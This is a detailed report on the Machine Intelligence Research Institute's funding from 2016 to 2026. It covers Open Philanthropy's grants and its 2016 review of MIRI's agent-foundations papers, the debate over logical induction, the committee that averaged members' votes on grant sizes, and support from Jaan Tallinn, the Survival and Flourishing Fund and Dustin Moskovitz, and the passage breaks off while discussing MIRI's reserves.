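# MIRI's funding after Open Philanthropy: Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and other donors

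## Who are MIRI and its funders, and how does grant money reach it?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, funded by donations, that tries to protect humanity from AI systems smarter than people. Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation in San Francisco, recommended the grants that made up most of MIRI's institutional funding. It then recommended no further grants for MIRI's general work. By the usual account, MIRI then came to rely on Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who grew rich from Skype, and on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises Tallinn and a few other donors. Checking that account requires adding up gifts, but the name on a gift often doesn't show whose money it was.

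### MIRI from 2000 to today

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. For several years its people mostly wrote and argued in public about the dangers of AI, and co-hosted a conference called the Singularity Summit. The organisation sold its name and the conference in December 2012, according to doc.surf's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It became MIRI a month later and turned to full-time mathematical research. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would probably prioritise policy and communications over research from then on, and MIRI's *April 2024 newsletter* (2024) called them its "new top priority".

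MIRI and Open Philanthropy disagree slightly about MIRI's early years. MIRI (2025) says technical research was its main focus from 2000 until about 2022. When it wrote up its first grant to MIRI in 2016, Open Philanthropy dated the turn to research to 2013 and described MIRI's earlier work as mainly public argument. If Open Philanthropy is right, MIRI's present work is partly a return to what it did at the start.

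MIRI now aims to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide, as Duleba (2024) put it in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*. At the end of 2025, a communications team of roughly seven people, including Yudkowsky, made the case to the public, and a technical governance team worked on how governments could carry out such a halt, including a draft international agreement. MIRI also does a little in-house alignment research. Malo Bourgon is chief executive and Nate Soares is president; Soares and Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

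MIRI was spending about $2 million a year in 2016. From 2019 to 2024 it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year, and it expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025.

### Agent foundations

When Open Philanthropy first considered a grant to MIRI, it had to judge research that MIRI calls agent foundations, which is mathematics about how an idealised reasoning agent should form beliefs, make decisions and reason about itself. One of the problems is logical uncertainty, or how confident a reasoner should be in a mathematical statement that it has not yet had time to prove or refute.

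Suppose somebody writes down a thousand-digit number and asks whether it is prime. The digits alone determine the answer, but a reasoner that has not run a test still has to guess, and some guesses are better than others. About one in 2,300 numbers of that length is prime, so 1 in 2,300 is a sensible first guess. The reasoner then notices that the last digit is odd, which doubles the probability to about 1 in 1,150. Adding up the digits shows that the number is not divisible by 3, which raises the probability to about 1 in 770. The reasoner changed its estimate by thinking for longer, without learning anything new about the world.

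Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the outset, as if the reasoner had already worked through all of mathematics. MIRI's researchers wanted rules for reasoners with limited time. They also wanted to know how a computer system could reason reliably about computations similar or identical to its own, a problem called reflective reasoning. MIRI classed both problems as "highly reliable agent design". The rough idea is that people who cannot define good reasoning on paper will struggle to tell whether a powerful machine is doing it.

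### Moskovitz, Tuna and Open Philanthropy

Dustin Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give much of it away through a foundation called Good Ventures, and they rely on the staff of Open Philanthropy for most of their giving. The staff look for promising organisations, investigate them and recommend how much to give. Good Ventures then pays most of the recommended grants.

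So "Open Philanthropy funds MIRI" is shorthand for "Open Philanthropy recommends that a donor fund MIRI". Open Philanthropy uses both wordings. In the 2016 write-up, its staff wrote that it "recommended a grant of $500,000" and, in the next sentence, "We made this grant". MIRI uses the shorthand too. Its *Top Contributors* list, which runs to April 2026, credits $15,925,143 to Open Philanthropy and has no line for Good Ventures.

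The shorthand is usually harmless, but it misleads when a donor gives without an adviser's recommendation. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports a gift of $10 million and names Moskovitz in MIRI's thanks for it, without mentioning his advisers. Moskovitz can therefore be one of MIRI's largest donors even if Open Philanthropy has stopped recommending grants to MIRI.

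Two later developments can confuse readers of the records. First, Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists it under both names among the backers of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in the same field. Second, the value of Moskovitz's early investment in the AI company Anthropic has risen. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) relays a *New York Times* forecast, published the day Anthropic went public in November 2026, that his stake would be worth billions. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), published two months earlier, tied the next wave of AI safety funding to such stock-market listings.

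### Tallinn, BERI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian, was one of the engineers who built Skype. His money has travelled to MIRI by more than one road.

One of them runs through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that works with university groups studying threats to human survival. Andrew Critch, a former research fellow at MIRI, co-founded it, and Tallinn's donations funded its programme of grants to organisations. In 2019 that programme gave about $2 million to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Critch set up with Tallinn's support.

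SFF's organisers call it a "virtual fund" and describe it as a website for collecting and evaluating applications. A changing group of independent assessors reads the applications and recommends grants through the S-process, which converts their estimates of what each additional dollar would achieve into grant amounts. Donors then pay for the grants. SFF also has its own donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. With this kind of account, a donor permanently gives money to a public charity and then advises the charity on where to send it. That account paid for SFF's first grants in 2019. From 2021 on, SFF's list of grants shows an outside donor for each one, usually Tallinn.

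In the first half of 2020, SFF's assessors recommended $340,000 for MIRI. Of this, $280,000 came from Tallinn, $40,000 from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, and $20,000 from SFF's own account. "SFF gave MIRI $340,000" is therefore shorthand, just as "Open Philanthropy funds MIRI" is. The advisers differ more than the donors do. Open Philanthropy has permanent staff who investigate a grant over months, whereas SFF convenes new assessors for each round.

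MIRI's list of contributors has separate entries for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Tallinn and BERI, but much of the money under all three goes back to Tallinn. By 2026, Tallinn's and Moskovitz's funding had also become harder to separate. SFF named Tallinn as the funder when it opened that year's round, but the results, an expected $63.64 million in all, list Moskovitz alongside him as a source of many of the grants.

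### Four terms from the accounts

General support is money that the recipient may spend on any of its work, though the donor may still limit when it is spent. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes a general support grant of $2,652,500 over two years, made in February 2019. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes an anonymous gift of cryptocurrency that MIRI sold for $15,592,829. The gift came with the understanding that MIRI would spend no more than $2.5 million of it in each year from 2021 to 2024. The remaining $5.6 million or so became available in 2025.

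MIRI likes to keep reserves (money in hand) equal to at least two years of expected spending. Late in 2025, its middle estimate for the coming year's budget was $8 million, so its reserve goal was $16 million. It expected to end the year with $10 million and made the $6 million shortfall the target of its December fundraiser, its first since 2019.

With a matching grant, the funder pays one dollar for each dollar that other donors give, up to a limit. SFF's entire 2025 award to MIRI, $1,607,000, was a matching grant. Other donors gave $1.8 million before the deadline, so MIRI secured the full match. MIRI's contributor list credits donors with both their own gifts and any matching funds those gifts drew in, so adding up the list may count some dollars twice.

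A pass-through grant goes to MIRI as the legal host of somebody else's project. Small projects often have no charitable registration, so an established charity receives the money on their behalf. The best-known project MIRI hosts is AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop. In SFF's 2026 results, MIRI is listed as the receiving charity for $351,000 meant for AI Impacts and $500,000 meant for the Eisenstat Research Program. Searching those results for MIRI's name would turn up $851,000, but the round awarded nothing for MIRI's own work.

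### Main gifts and changes of strategy, 2016 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | MIRI adds a machine-learning research agenda to agent foundations | Open Philanthropy |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy recommends its first grant, $500,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy recommends $3.75 million over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| 2017 | An anonymous cryptocurrency investor gives $1.01 million in ether | MIRI |
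| February 2019 | Open Philanthropy recommends $2,652,500 over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| 2019 | SFF starts with about $2 million from BERI | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| April 2020 | Open Philanthropy recommends about $7.7 million over two years | doc.surf |
| 2020 | SFF recommends $340,000, then $543,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| May 2021 | The anonymous investor of 2017 gives cryptocurrency that MIRI sells for $15,592,829 | MIRI |
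| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, gives ether worth $4,378,159 | MIRI |
| About 2022 | Technical research ceases to be MIRI's main focus | MIRI |
| January 2024 | MIRI announces that policy and communications will probably outrank research | MIRI |
| 2024 | SFF recommends $54,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| 2025 | SFF awards a matching grant of $1,607,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
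| December 2025 | MIRI's fundraiser brings in $1,802,437 before matching | MIRI |
| January 2026 | An anonymous donor offers $2.9 million | MIRI |
| Early 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz gives $10 million | MIRI |
| 2026 | SFF's main round includes pass-through grants but none for MIRI itself | Survival and Flourishing Fund |

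## What did Open Philanthropy doubt about MIRI's research, and why did its grants still grow?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made little progress on agent foundations and that the research was unlikely to do much to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. It recommended $500,000 for MIRI anyway. By 2020 its grants came to more than $4 million a year, although its staff wrote that their view of the basic arguments for and against hadn't changed much. The first big increase was largely due to one enthusiastic review by an outside researcher. A committee set the later amounts by averaging its members' votes and published almost no reasons for them.

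### How the 2016 review worked

Few people outside MIRI knew its subject well enough to judge its research, so Open Philanthropy's staff ran something like a peer review. They asked MIRI for its most noteworthy work of the previous 18 months, with a preference for work by newer employees, because they wanted to know what one more researcher would add. They also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, who was now one of their advisers. MIRI sent four papers and one result that it had not yet written up.

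The four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who had just written a paper together on safety problems in machine learning. Two of them read each MIRI paper. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Most papers had two of these outside reviewers, but a paper on automated proof had only one because so few people were qualified to review it.

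*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016) reprints the email in which Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, divided the questions between the outside reviewers and the advisers. He wanted the outside reviewers to judge whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and how much they added to the understanding of reasoning with limited time. He left the question of AI risk to the advisers, who had to say how far each paper advanced MIRI's own programme and how much further work of the same kind would help.

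Daniel Dewey, the officer responsible for Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its research mattered. Only he and Christiano reviewed the unwritten result, called logical induction, because MIRI had asked them to keep it confidential. Finally, Beckstead, Dewey, the advisers and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, met for a day to compare their impressions.

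### What the reviewers made of the papers

The best-received paper concerned programs that rewrite themselves. Suppose a program will install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version will rely on its own proofs when it installs the next one, so the old program must show that those proofs are reliable. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a consistent logical system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so a program can't fully verify a successor that reasons in exactly the same logic.

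Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar worked around the problem by arranging programs in levels. A program at one level assumes slightly more about the existence of very large infinite sets than a program at the level below, and the extra assumption lets it approve the lower one. A program that starts at level 10 can therefore approve a chain of ten successors, each one level lower than the last. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the method in HOL, a logic in which computers can check proofs.

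Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) records the outside reviewer's guess that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. The same reviewer called the paper an important milestone but noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program. The two advisers who read it were less enthusiastic. One rated it about as promising as other safety research. The other thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but still felt "really unexcited about this as safety research", because they expected real AI systems to rely mostly on rules of thumb and seldom on proofs.

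Two other papers dealt with logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't been settled. For example, a sensible reasoner gives a probability of about 1 in 10 to the claim that some very distant digit of pi is a 7, and makes sure that the probabilities for the ten possible digits add up to 1, since exactly one of them is correct. *Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, describes a program that takes a statement and a number n and returns a probability. As n grows, the probabilities converge and become consistent with the logical relations between statements.

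One outside reviewer objected that the program is hopelessly slow because its running time is doubly exponential in n. If that means 2^(2^n) steps, n = 5 takes about 4 billion steps and n = 6 about 18 billion billion. Anyone who needed an answer soon would have to stop at a small n, and the reviewer suspected that there was no general way to tell how far that early answer was from the final one. An adviser made a related complaint about safety. The paper guarantees what a reasoner will believe eventually, but a real machine acts after a limited time. It could satisfy the paper's definition and still be certain of something false when it acted.

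Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. The existing ideal methods of learning from evidence can't run on any computer, and they don't cover mathematical conjectures, so he thought a method that a computer could run in principle was progress.

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, is about noticing patterns in the results of a series of computations. The later computations take longer and longer to finish, so a forecaster predicting their results waits longer and longer to learn how it did. The outside reviewers liked this paper least. One thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert could do it in a couple of weeks, and found gaps in the proof. This reviewer also asked why MIRI had not used the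 standard method, which combines a group of forecasters and gives more weight to those with better records so far.

Soares had a good answer to that question. Suppose you flip a coin and write the result down a thousand times, then flip it again and write that result down ten thousand times, and so on. Forecasters see each batch only when it is complete, so the right forecast for a new batch is fifty-fifty. But after a batch of heads, a forecaster who always predicts heads has been right thousands of times in a row, and the standard method gives the most weight to that wrong forecaster. The method in MIRI's paper avoids this error if one of the forecasters it draws on already makes the best possible predictions. The adviser who reviewed the paper thought this condition assumed away most of the difficulty. Soares agreed that the result was small, and Taylor posted clarifications of the proof.

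### Open Philanthropy's conclusions

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations, and that the research had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other work it might support. Its staff were much less sure of the second conclusion. Some advisers thought versions of MIRI's approach could be valuable if pursued well, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most hopeful.

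The reviewers generally found MIRI's progress "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the notable exception of the paper on self-updating programs. The staff summarized the advisers' discussion by comparing the total output to about what they might expect from an intelligent graduate student working without a supervisor for one to three years. The advisers stressed that the student was unsupervised because they thought a supervised one would get substantially more done in the same time.

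The advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI worked on was crucial to making AI safe. They agreed most strongly that this work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning (training large neural networks on data) produces AI that transforms the world within 20 years. One adviser reasoned in a review that engineers would train such systems to reason well and then test whether they did, without ever having a set of principles from which to prove that they would.

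The evidence behind these conclusions varies in strength. Open Philanthropy judged MIRI's progress from a small sample that deliberately favoured newer staff, and it didn't thoroughly review MIRI's new machine learning agenda because hardly any of that work existed yet. Its judgement on relevance drew on Dewey's 100 hours and the advisers' long acquaintance with the field, but Open Philanthropy's staff admitted that they weren't confident they fully understood MIRI's research.

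Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". It believed MIRI had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem of giving machines the right goals, or afraid to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI. Its staff mentioned cases of unprofessional behaviour, without giving details, and worried that MIRI had little contact with universities and almost no practical experience of machine learning.

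### Why $500,000?

Open Philanthropy's staff thought they could defend giving any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. Giving $1.5 million a year for two years would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and let it hire another four to six researchers. The staff rejected that amount mainly because of their doubts about agent foundations.

Open Philanthropy had several reasons to give something. It might be wrong about the research, and if it was, MIRI would find it harder than most groups to raise money elsewhere. A grant might draw more technical people into a field that had very few. MIRI had also been writing about the problem of giving AI the right goals since 2001, well before most other people took an interest. The advisers and decision-makers broadly agreed that it deserved some support for that. A small part of the money was compensation for the time MIRI's senior staff had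 spent on the review.

Open Philanthropy chose the amount partly to "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". At $500,000 a year, MIRI would get about what Open Philanthropy expected to offer good university researchers in the field, though less than the very best. Donors could see that Open Philanthropy valued MIRI but wasn't prepared to meet all its needs. This concern with signalling matters for what came later, because a grant is weaker evidence of a funder's enthusiasm once the funder has made many others like it.

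The staff saw a strong chance of renewing the grant after a year and planned a deeper reassessment after two. To renew it then, they would probably need a stronger and more easily checked case that the research was relevant, or impressive results from the machine-learning agenda, or some other new benefit. They wrote that without a stronger case for the research, they were unlikely to keep renewing their support for more than two or three years.

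Despite Open Philanthropy's criticisms, its grant was the largest MIRI had received, as MIRI (2016) announced. Other donors didn't follow its lead, and with four days left in its 2016 fundraiser, MIRI had raised about $384,000, compared with $955,000 from its 2015 fundraisers. Soares wondered whether donors thought Open Philanthropy would now meet MIRI's funding needs, or had taken its write-up as advice to give less. He couldn't tell, and the donors may have had other reasons.

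### How MIRI answered the reviewers

MIRI accepted that the reviews were mostly negative and called many of the criticisms reasonable. But it could also point to a forecast Soares had sent Beckstead before any reviews came in, which gave his probabilities that an outside reviewer would judge each paper "bad", "meh" or "good".

| Paper | Forecast: bad / meh / good | What the reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
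| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (self-updating programs) | 25% / 65% / 10% | The outside reviewer was strongly favourable |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Both outside reviewers were unenthusiastic |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% / 57% / 8% | Both outside reviewers were negative and questioned the proofs |
| *Optimal Predictors* (Vadim Kosoy's unpublished draft) | 40% / 35% / 25% | Opinions were very mixed |

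MIRI correctly forecast bad reviews. That alone doesn't make the reviews wrong, but MIRI expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have time for the long conversations they needed to see the point. If that's right, a bad review is weak evidence that the work is unimportant. Suppose important work of this kind has a 20% chance of impressing a reviewer and unimportant work has a 10% chance. Someone who starts out at 50% on whether a paper is important, and then finds that two independent reviewers were unimpressed, should drop only to about 44%.

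Soares's forecast was wrong in two places, however. He gave the paper on self-updating programs only a 10% chance of a good outside review, but it got a glowing one from somebody who had not had long conversations with MIRI. So an outsider could recognise good technical work by MIRI when it resembled work in their own field. Soares also wrote that he would be quite surprised if reviewers called the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect. One reviewer found that the proofs as written did not establish the result, but thought MIRI could probably repair them.

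Soares also thought that Open Philanthropy had reviewed the wrong things. MIRI counted *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as a single achievement, which was finding that a simple way to make a reasoner respect logic didn't fit with a simple way to make it notice patterns. This showed MIRI's researchers what a better theory would have to do and led them to logical induction. A reviewer who received only one of the papers would see an easy theorem and miss the reason for proving it.

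MIRI had also proposed a paper on the "grain of truth" problem, which concerns how reasoners can learn to predict each other when each is trying to model the rest. Soares put its chance of a good outside review at more than 40%, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet other selection criteria. Soares later called the whole episode an honest miscommunication. He had meant to warn Beckstead that the papers revealed little about the quality of MIRI's work, but Beckstead's team had understood only that the outside reviews would reveal little. The team therefore gave weight to the advisers' reviews of the same papers, which surprised MIRI.

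One unpersuaded critic pointed out that MIRI knew people doubted its technical quality and should have sent the papers most likely to impress academics. He also found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before. If Dewey couldn't see the value of the research after 100 hours, he argued, the simplest explanation was that it wasn't very valuable. Soares conceded that he had explained himself badly to Dewey until late in the process, and said a draft of Dewey's had revealed many misunderstandings between them. But he still thought the ideas took an unusually long time to convey.

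The critic is more convincing about relevance, because the advisers and Dewey had much more evidence than a couple of papers. MIRI's complaint about progress is fair, because Open Philanthropy judged the output partly by two papers that MIRI itself didn't think impressive on their own, while the result MIRI was proudest of had no outside review.

### Dewey's 10 per cent

Dewey returned to the subject in 2017, before Open Philanthropy renewed its support, in a long essay on highly reliable agent design. He thought this research aimed at a complete and principled account of reasoning. The essay gave his own opinion, and he warned that some colleagues disagreed with parts of it.

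Dewey first stated the case for the research as fairly as he could. On this argument, advanced AI will have enormous effects, and people may be unable to step in once it is powerful enough. Designers who lack a satisfying account of good reasoning will make many mistakes, and even a small one could be catastrophic, so they should work out that account first. Dewey accepted much of this. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, that some design errors would lead to disaster, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they didn't understand its workings well enough to have confidence in it.

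Dewey doubted that MIRI's kind of formal account of reasoning would ever apply to a real machine. He knew of no case in which engineers had predicted, explained or fixed an AI system's faults using a complete set of axioms for reasoning. The closest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and needs unlimited computing power. Two accomplished researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired them, but he had not seen anybody use it to make a real system work better. He also thought that more AI researchers would have taken up MIRI's approach by 2017 if it were promising.

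For these reasons Dewey put the chance that mature research of this kind would significantly help people build safe AI at around 20%, assuming that nobody did much other safety research. He lowered the estimate to about 10% when he took other research into account, and he thought this lower figure should guide funding decisions. He was more hopeful about training machines to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a machine would reach a terrible decision only through a series of steps that people would endorse, which seemed unlikely, and it could learn to check with people whenever it was unsure. If this approach worked, there would be little need for MIRI's theory.

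Soares's best reply was that some early design choices seem minor but later become almost impossible to undo. He didn't think every flaw would end in catastrophe, and expected most failed designs not to work or to be visibly unsafe. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. Soares feared that people who started building advanced AI without understanding reasoning would make similar choices and discover the problem when it was too late to start again.

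He also thought Dewey had picked the wrong precedent, because AIXI mostly combined ideas that researchers already had. Probability theory was a better comparison, since engineers routinely use it to understand why learning methods work, even methods that only approximate it. Soares hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in the same way. This is a good argument for studying logical uncertainty but a weaker one for MIRI's larger ambition, since engineers benefited greatly from probability theory without having a complete account of reasoning.

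Dewey and Soares agreed more than this exchange suggests. In his earlier comments on the reviews, Soares had agreed that people would probably not have a principled understanding of the first machines to surpass them. He disagreed with Open Philanthropy's advisers about how dangerous that would be and whether basic research could change which kind of AI arrived first, questions that a review of five papers could not settle.

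Although Dewey gave MIRI's research a 10% chance of significantly helping to make AI safe, he didn't recommend that Open Philanthropy stop funding it. Such a chance is worth a good deal of money, especially when hardly anyone else will pay for the research. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size for the purpose, and he was ambivalent about using Good Ventures' money to expand this line of work. Open Philanthropy still more than doubled its annual support within months.

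### Logical induction and the grant of 2017

By then MIRI had written up logical induction, the result it had asked Dewey and Christiano to keep confidential. Garrabrant and his co-authors imagine a market in which traders buy and sell bets on mathematical statements. A bet pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The prices count as good reasoning if no trader who follows an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

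Prices that meet this condition combine the two abilities that had seemed incompatible. Suppose the bets on the ten possible values of a digit of pi repeatedly cost 90 cents in total. A trader could buy all ten each time, collect $1 and make 10 cents without risk. So the prices must become consistent with logic in the long run. They must also reflect patterns, because if the market kept pricing a 7 at 5 cents when about one digit in ten was a 7, a trader could profit by buying that bet every time. "Logical Induction" proved that a computer can produce prices that no such trader can exploit forever, although the method is far too slow to use.

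Open Philanthropy received a very positive review of this work from an unnamed machine-learning researcher, whom it described as interested in AI safety and widely regarded as outstanding. It had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was so excited about MIRI's research. In October 2017 it recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, and said that it now aimed to pay about half of MIRI's budget.

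The review gave Open Philanthropy only part of what it had asked for in 2016. It was good evidence that MIRI could do first-rate technical work, but weaker evidence that the work would make AI safer. The staff wrote that most of their advisers' opinions and arguments still left them sceptical, though they had become more confident that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". They added that they wouldn't normally offer so much on the strength of one review, but they also took into account things they had already liked about MIRI, including its early work on AI risk and its unusual point of view.

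Open Philanthropy also had less reason to worry about what a large grant would signal. In 2016 it had made few grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would have looked like a strong endorsement. A year later it had made several more. Some of the increase would therefore have been possible even if MIRI had done nothing new.

### A committee that averaged its votes

From 2019 Open Philanthropy used a committee to set MIRI's grants. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers who dealt with several of its largest grantees in the effective altruism movement. The members read written material from the grantees, met to discuss it, and then each proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the organisations. They could also vote to save some of the money for later. Each grant was the average of the members' proposals.

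Averaging favours organisations that divide opinion. Suppose five members would give MIRI nothing, $1 million, $2 million, $5 million and $12 million. The average is $4 million, while the largest grant that a majority would support is $2 million. Open Philanthropy chose averaging to leave room for individual judgement. This suited its wider policy of backing projects, such as MIRI, that will probably fail but could succeed on a grand scale.

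Open Philanthropy said it needed the committee partly because its staff had found it hard to decide how large these grants should be. They also felt they didn't understand the organisations well enough to hold them to account, given how much of the organisations' funding Open Philanthropy supplied. They warned that other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply they had investigated. A donor who took MIRI's growing grants as a sign that Open Philanthropy had re-examined MIRI and changed its mind would have made this mistake.

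In February 2019 the committee's votes led to a grant that eventually came to $2,652,500 over two years, on top of the 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy increased the award in November 2019 but did not publish the amount of the increase. In April 2020 MIRI put the second half of the 2019 grant at about $1.06 million (MIRI 2020), which suggests that the original award was about $2.1 million and the increase about $500,000.

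The next grant was much larger, at $7,703,750 over two years. With the money still to come from 2019, it gave MIRI about $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of what MIRI expected to spend in 2020 and 2021. That implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year, more than three times its budget at the time of the 2016 review. Dewey had thought MIRI was about the right size for one line of research, but this growth doesn't strictly contradict him, because his opinion did not cover anything else MIRI might do.

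Open Philanthropy explained this grant in a few lines, writing that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that the committee's combined judgements had set the figure. It didn't publish the votes, the members' names or the size of the budget they were dividing, so several explanations remain possible. The members may have come to think better of MIRI. If the budget had doubled and everyone had given MIRI the same share as before, its grant would have doubled without anyone changing their mind. A single new member with a high opinion of MIRI could also have raised the average considerably.

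Between 2016 and 2017, Open Philanthropy became somewhat more favourable to MIRI's research and explained why. Its grants kept growing after that, but there is no published sign that its opinion had improved further. In February 2022 it closed the committee and gave the work to two of its regular teams.

### Who paid for the 2020 grant?

The grant of $7,703,750 briefly had two sources. In November 2019, Karnofsky announced in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* that Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, would start by contributing around $5 million a year to Open Philanthropy's grants for the long-term future. When MIRI announced its grant in April 2020, it attributed about $6.24 million to Open Philanthropy's main funders and $1.46 million to the partnership with Delo.

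Open Philanthropy dropped its partnership with Delo after prosecutors charged him, and later said it had never received any funding from him. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna paid for all the grants he was supposed to help fund, and MIRI's grant stayed the same size.

Open Philanthropy's description of the grant on the Good Ventures website still reflects the original division. It gives the amount as $6,243,750, which is $1.46 million less than the full sum, so adding up MIRI's funding from that website produces too low a total. Readers who see MIRI's original announcement without its later correction will also credit Delo with a gift he didn't make.

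### Adding up the grants

Besides its general support, Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 for a project in which MIRI paid programmers a stipend while they retrained for AI safety work, for a total of five grants.

| Grant | Total | Per year | How Open Philanthropy chose the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| General support, 2016 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Staff decision after the review of five results |
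| General support, 2017 | $3,750,000 | $1,250,000 | Staff decision after the logical induction review |
| Retraining project | $150,000 | – | Discretionary grant |
| General support, 2019 | $2,652,500 | $1,326,250 | Average of committee votes |
| General support, 2020 | $7,703,750 | $3,851,875 | Average of committee votes |
| All five | $14,756,250 | – | – |

In its current list of contributors, MIRI credits Open Philanthropy with $15,925,143, which is $1,168,893 more than these five grants. Almost all of the difference was added after an older version of the list, where MIRI gave the total as $14,758,050, only $1,800 more than the grants. The near match also shows that MIRI counted the whole 2020 grant as Open Philanthropy's, including the part that Delo was going to pay.

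The older list already shows Vitalik Buterin's contributions at their current total, so it must date from after his large gift of May 2021. MIRI therefore later added nearly $1.17 million to the total it listed for Open Philanthropy, even though Open Philanthropy recommended no more general support after 2020. The increase is too small to include the $10 million that Moskovitz gave in 2026. Pass-through grants seem a likelier explanation than matching funds, which both versions of the list include. If so, $14.6 million of the $15.9 million was general support for MIRI, and the rest went to the retraining project and to other people's work.

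## Why did Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI stop after 2020?

Neither organisation appears to have given a public reason. The best explanation for 2022 and 2023 is that MIRI didn't need another grant, because cryptocurrency gifts had left it with enough money for about five years just as it was scaling back its research. By 2025 its reserves had run down, so concern about MIRI's reputation is a more plausible reason for the lack of a new grant by then, though most of the evidence for this is one well-informed critic's opinion.

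### An ending without an explanation

Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* dates Open Philanthropy's last general-support grant to MIRI to February 2020, and MIRI counted the money towards its 2020 and 2021 budgets. The grant ended on schedule and Open Philanthropy didn't renew its support. Saying that it "declined" to renew would imply that MIRI asked for more and Open Philanthropy refused, but no public record seems to show that either happened. MIRI may have applied and been turned down, been informally discouraged from applying, or seen no reason to ask.

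Open Philanthropy was still willing to send money through MIRI after its last grant to MIRI itself. In November 2020 it recommended $50,000 for AI Impacts, a research group that MIRI hosts, according to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)*.

Any explanation has to fit the order of events:

| Date | Event | Possible reason it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy recommends its last general-support grant | – |
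| December 2020 | MIRI announces that its newer research has disappointed | Weak research |
| May 2021 | MIRI receives two large cryptocurrency gifts | No need for money |
| End of 2021 | The two budget years that the grant was meant for are over | – |
| February 2022 | Open Philanthropy closes the committee that set MIRI's grants | Change of procedure |
| Late 2022 | Funding for work on the long-term future shrinks | General shortage |
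| January 2024 | MIRI announces its turn to policy and communications | Reputation |
| June 2024 | Good Ventures withdraws from some areas | Reputation |
| October 2025 | Open Philanthropy reports that Good Ventures has relaxed some limits | Reputation |
| Early 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz gives MIRI $10 million | Reputation |

### Did MIRI still need the money?

MIRI spent $7.5 million in 2020 and a similar amount in 2021, and planned to spend about $6 million in 2022. Late in 2021 it had around $30 million in cash and pledges, largely because of that year's cryptocurrency gifts. This was enough to cover about five years of spending.

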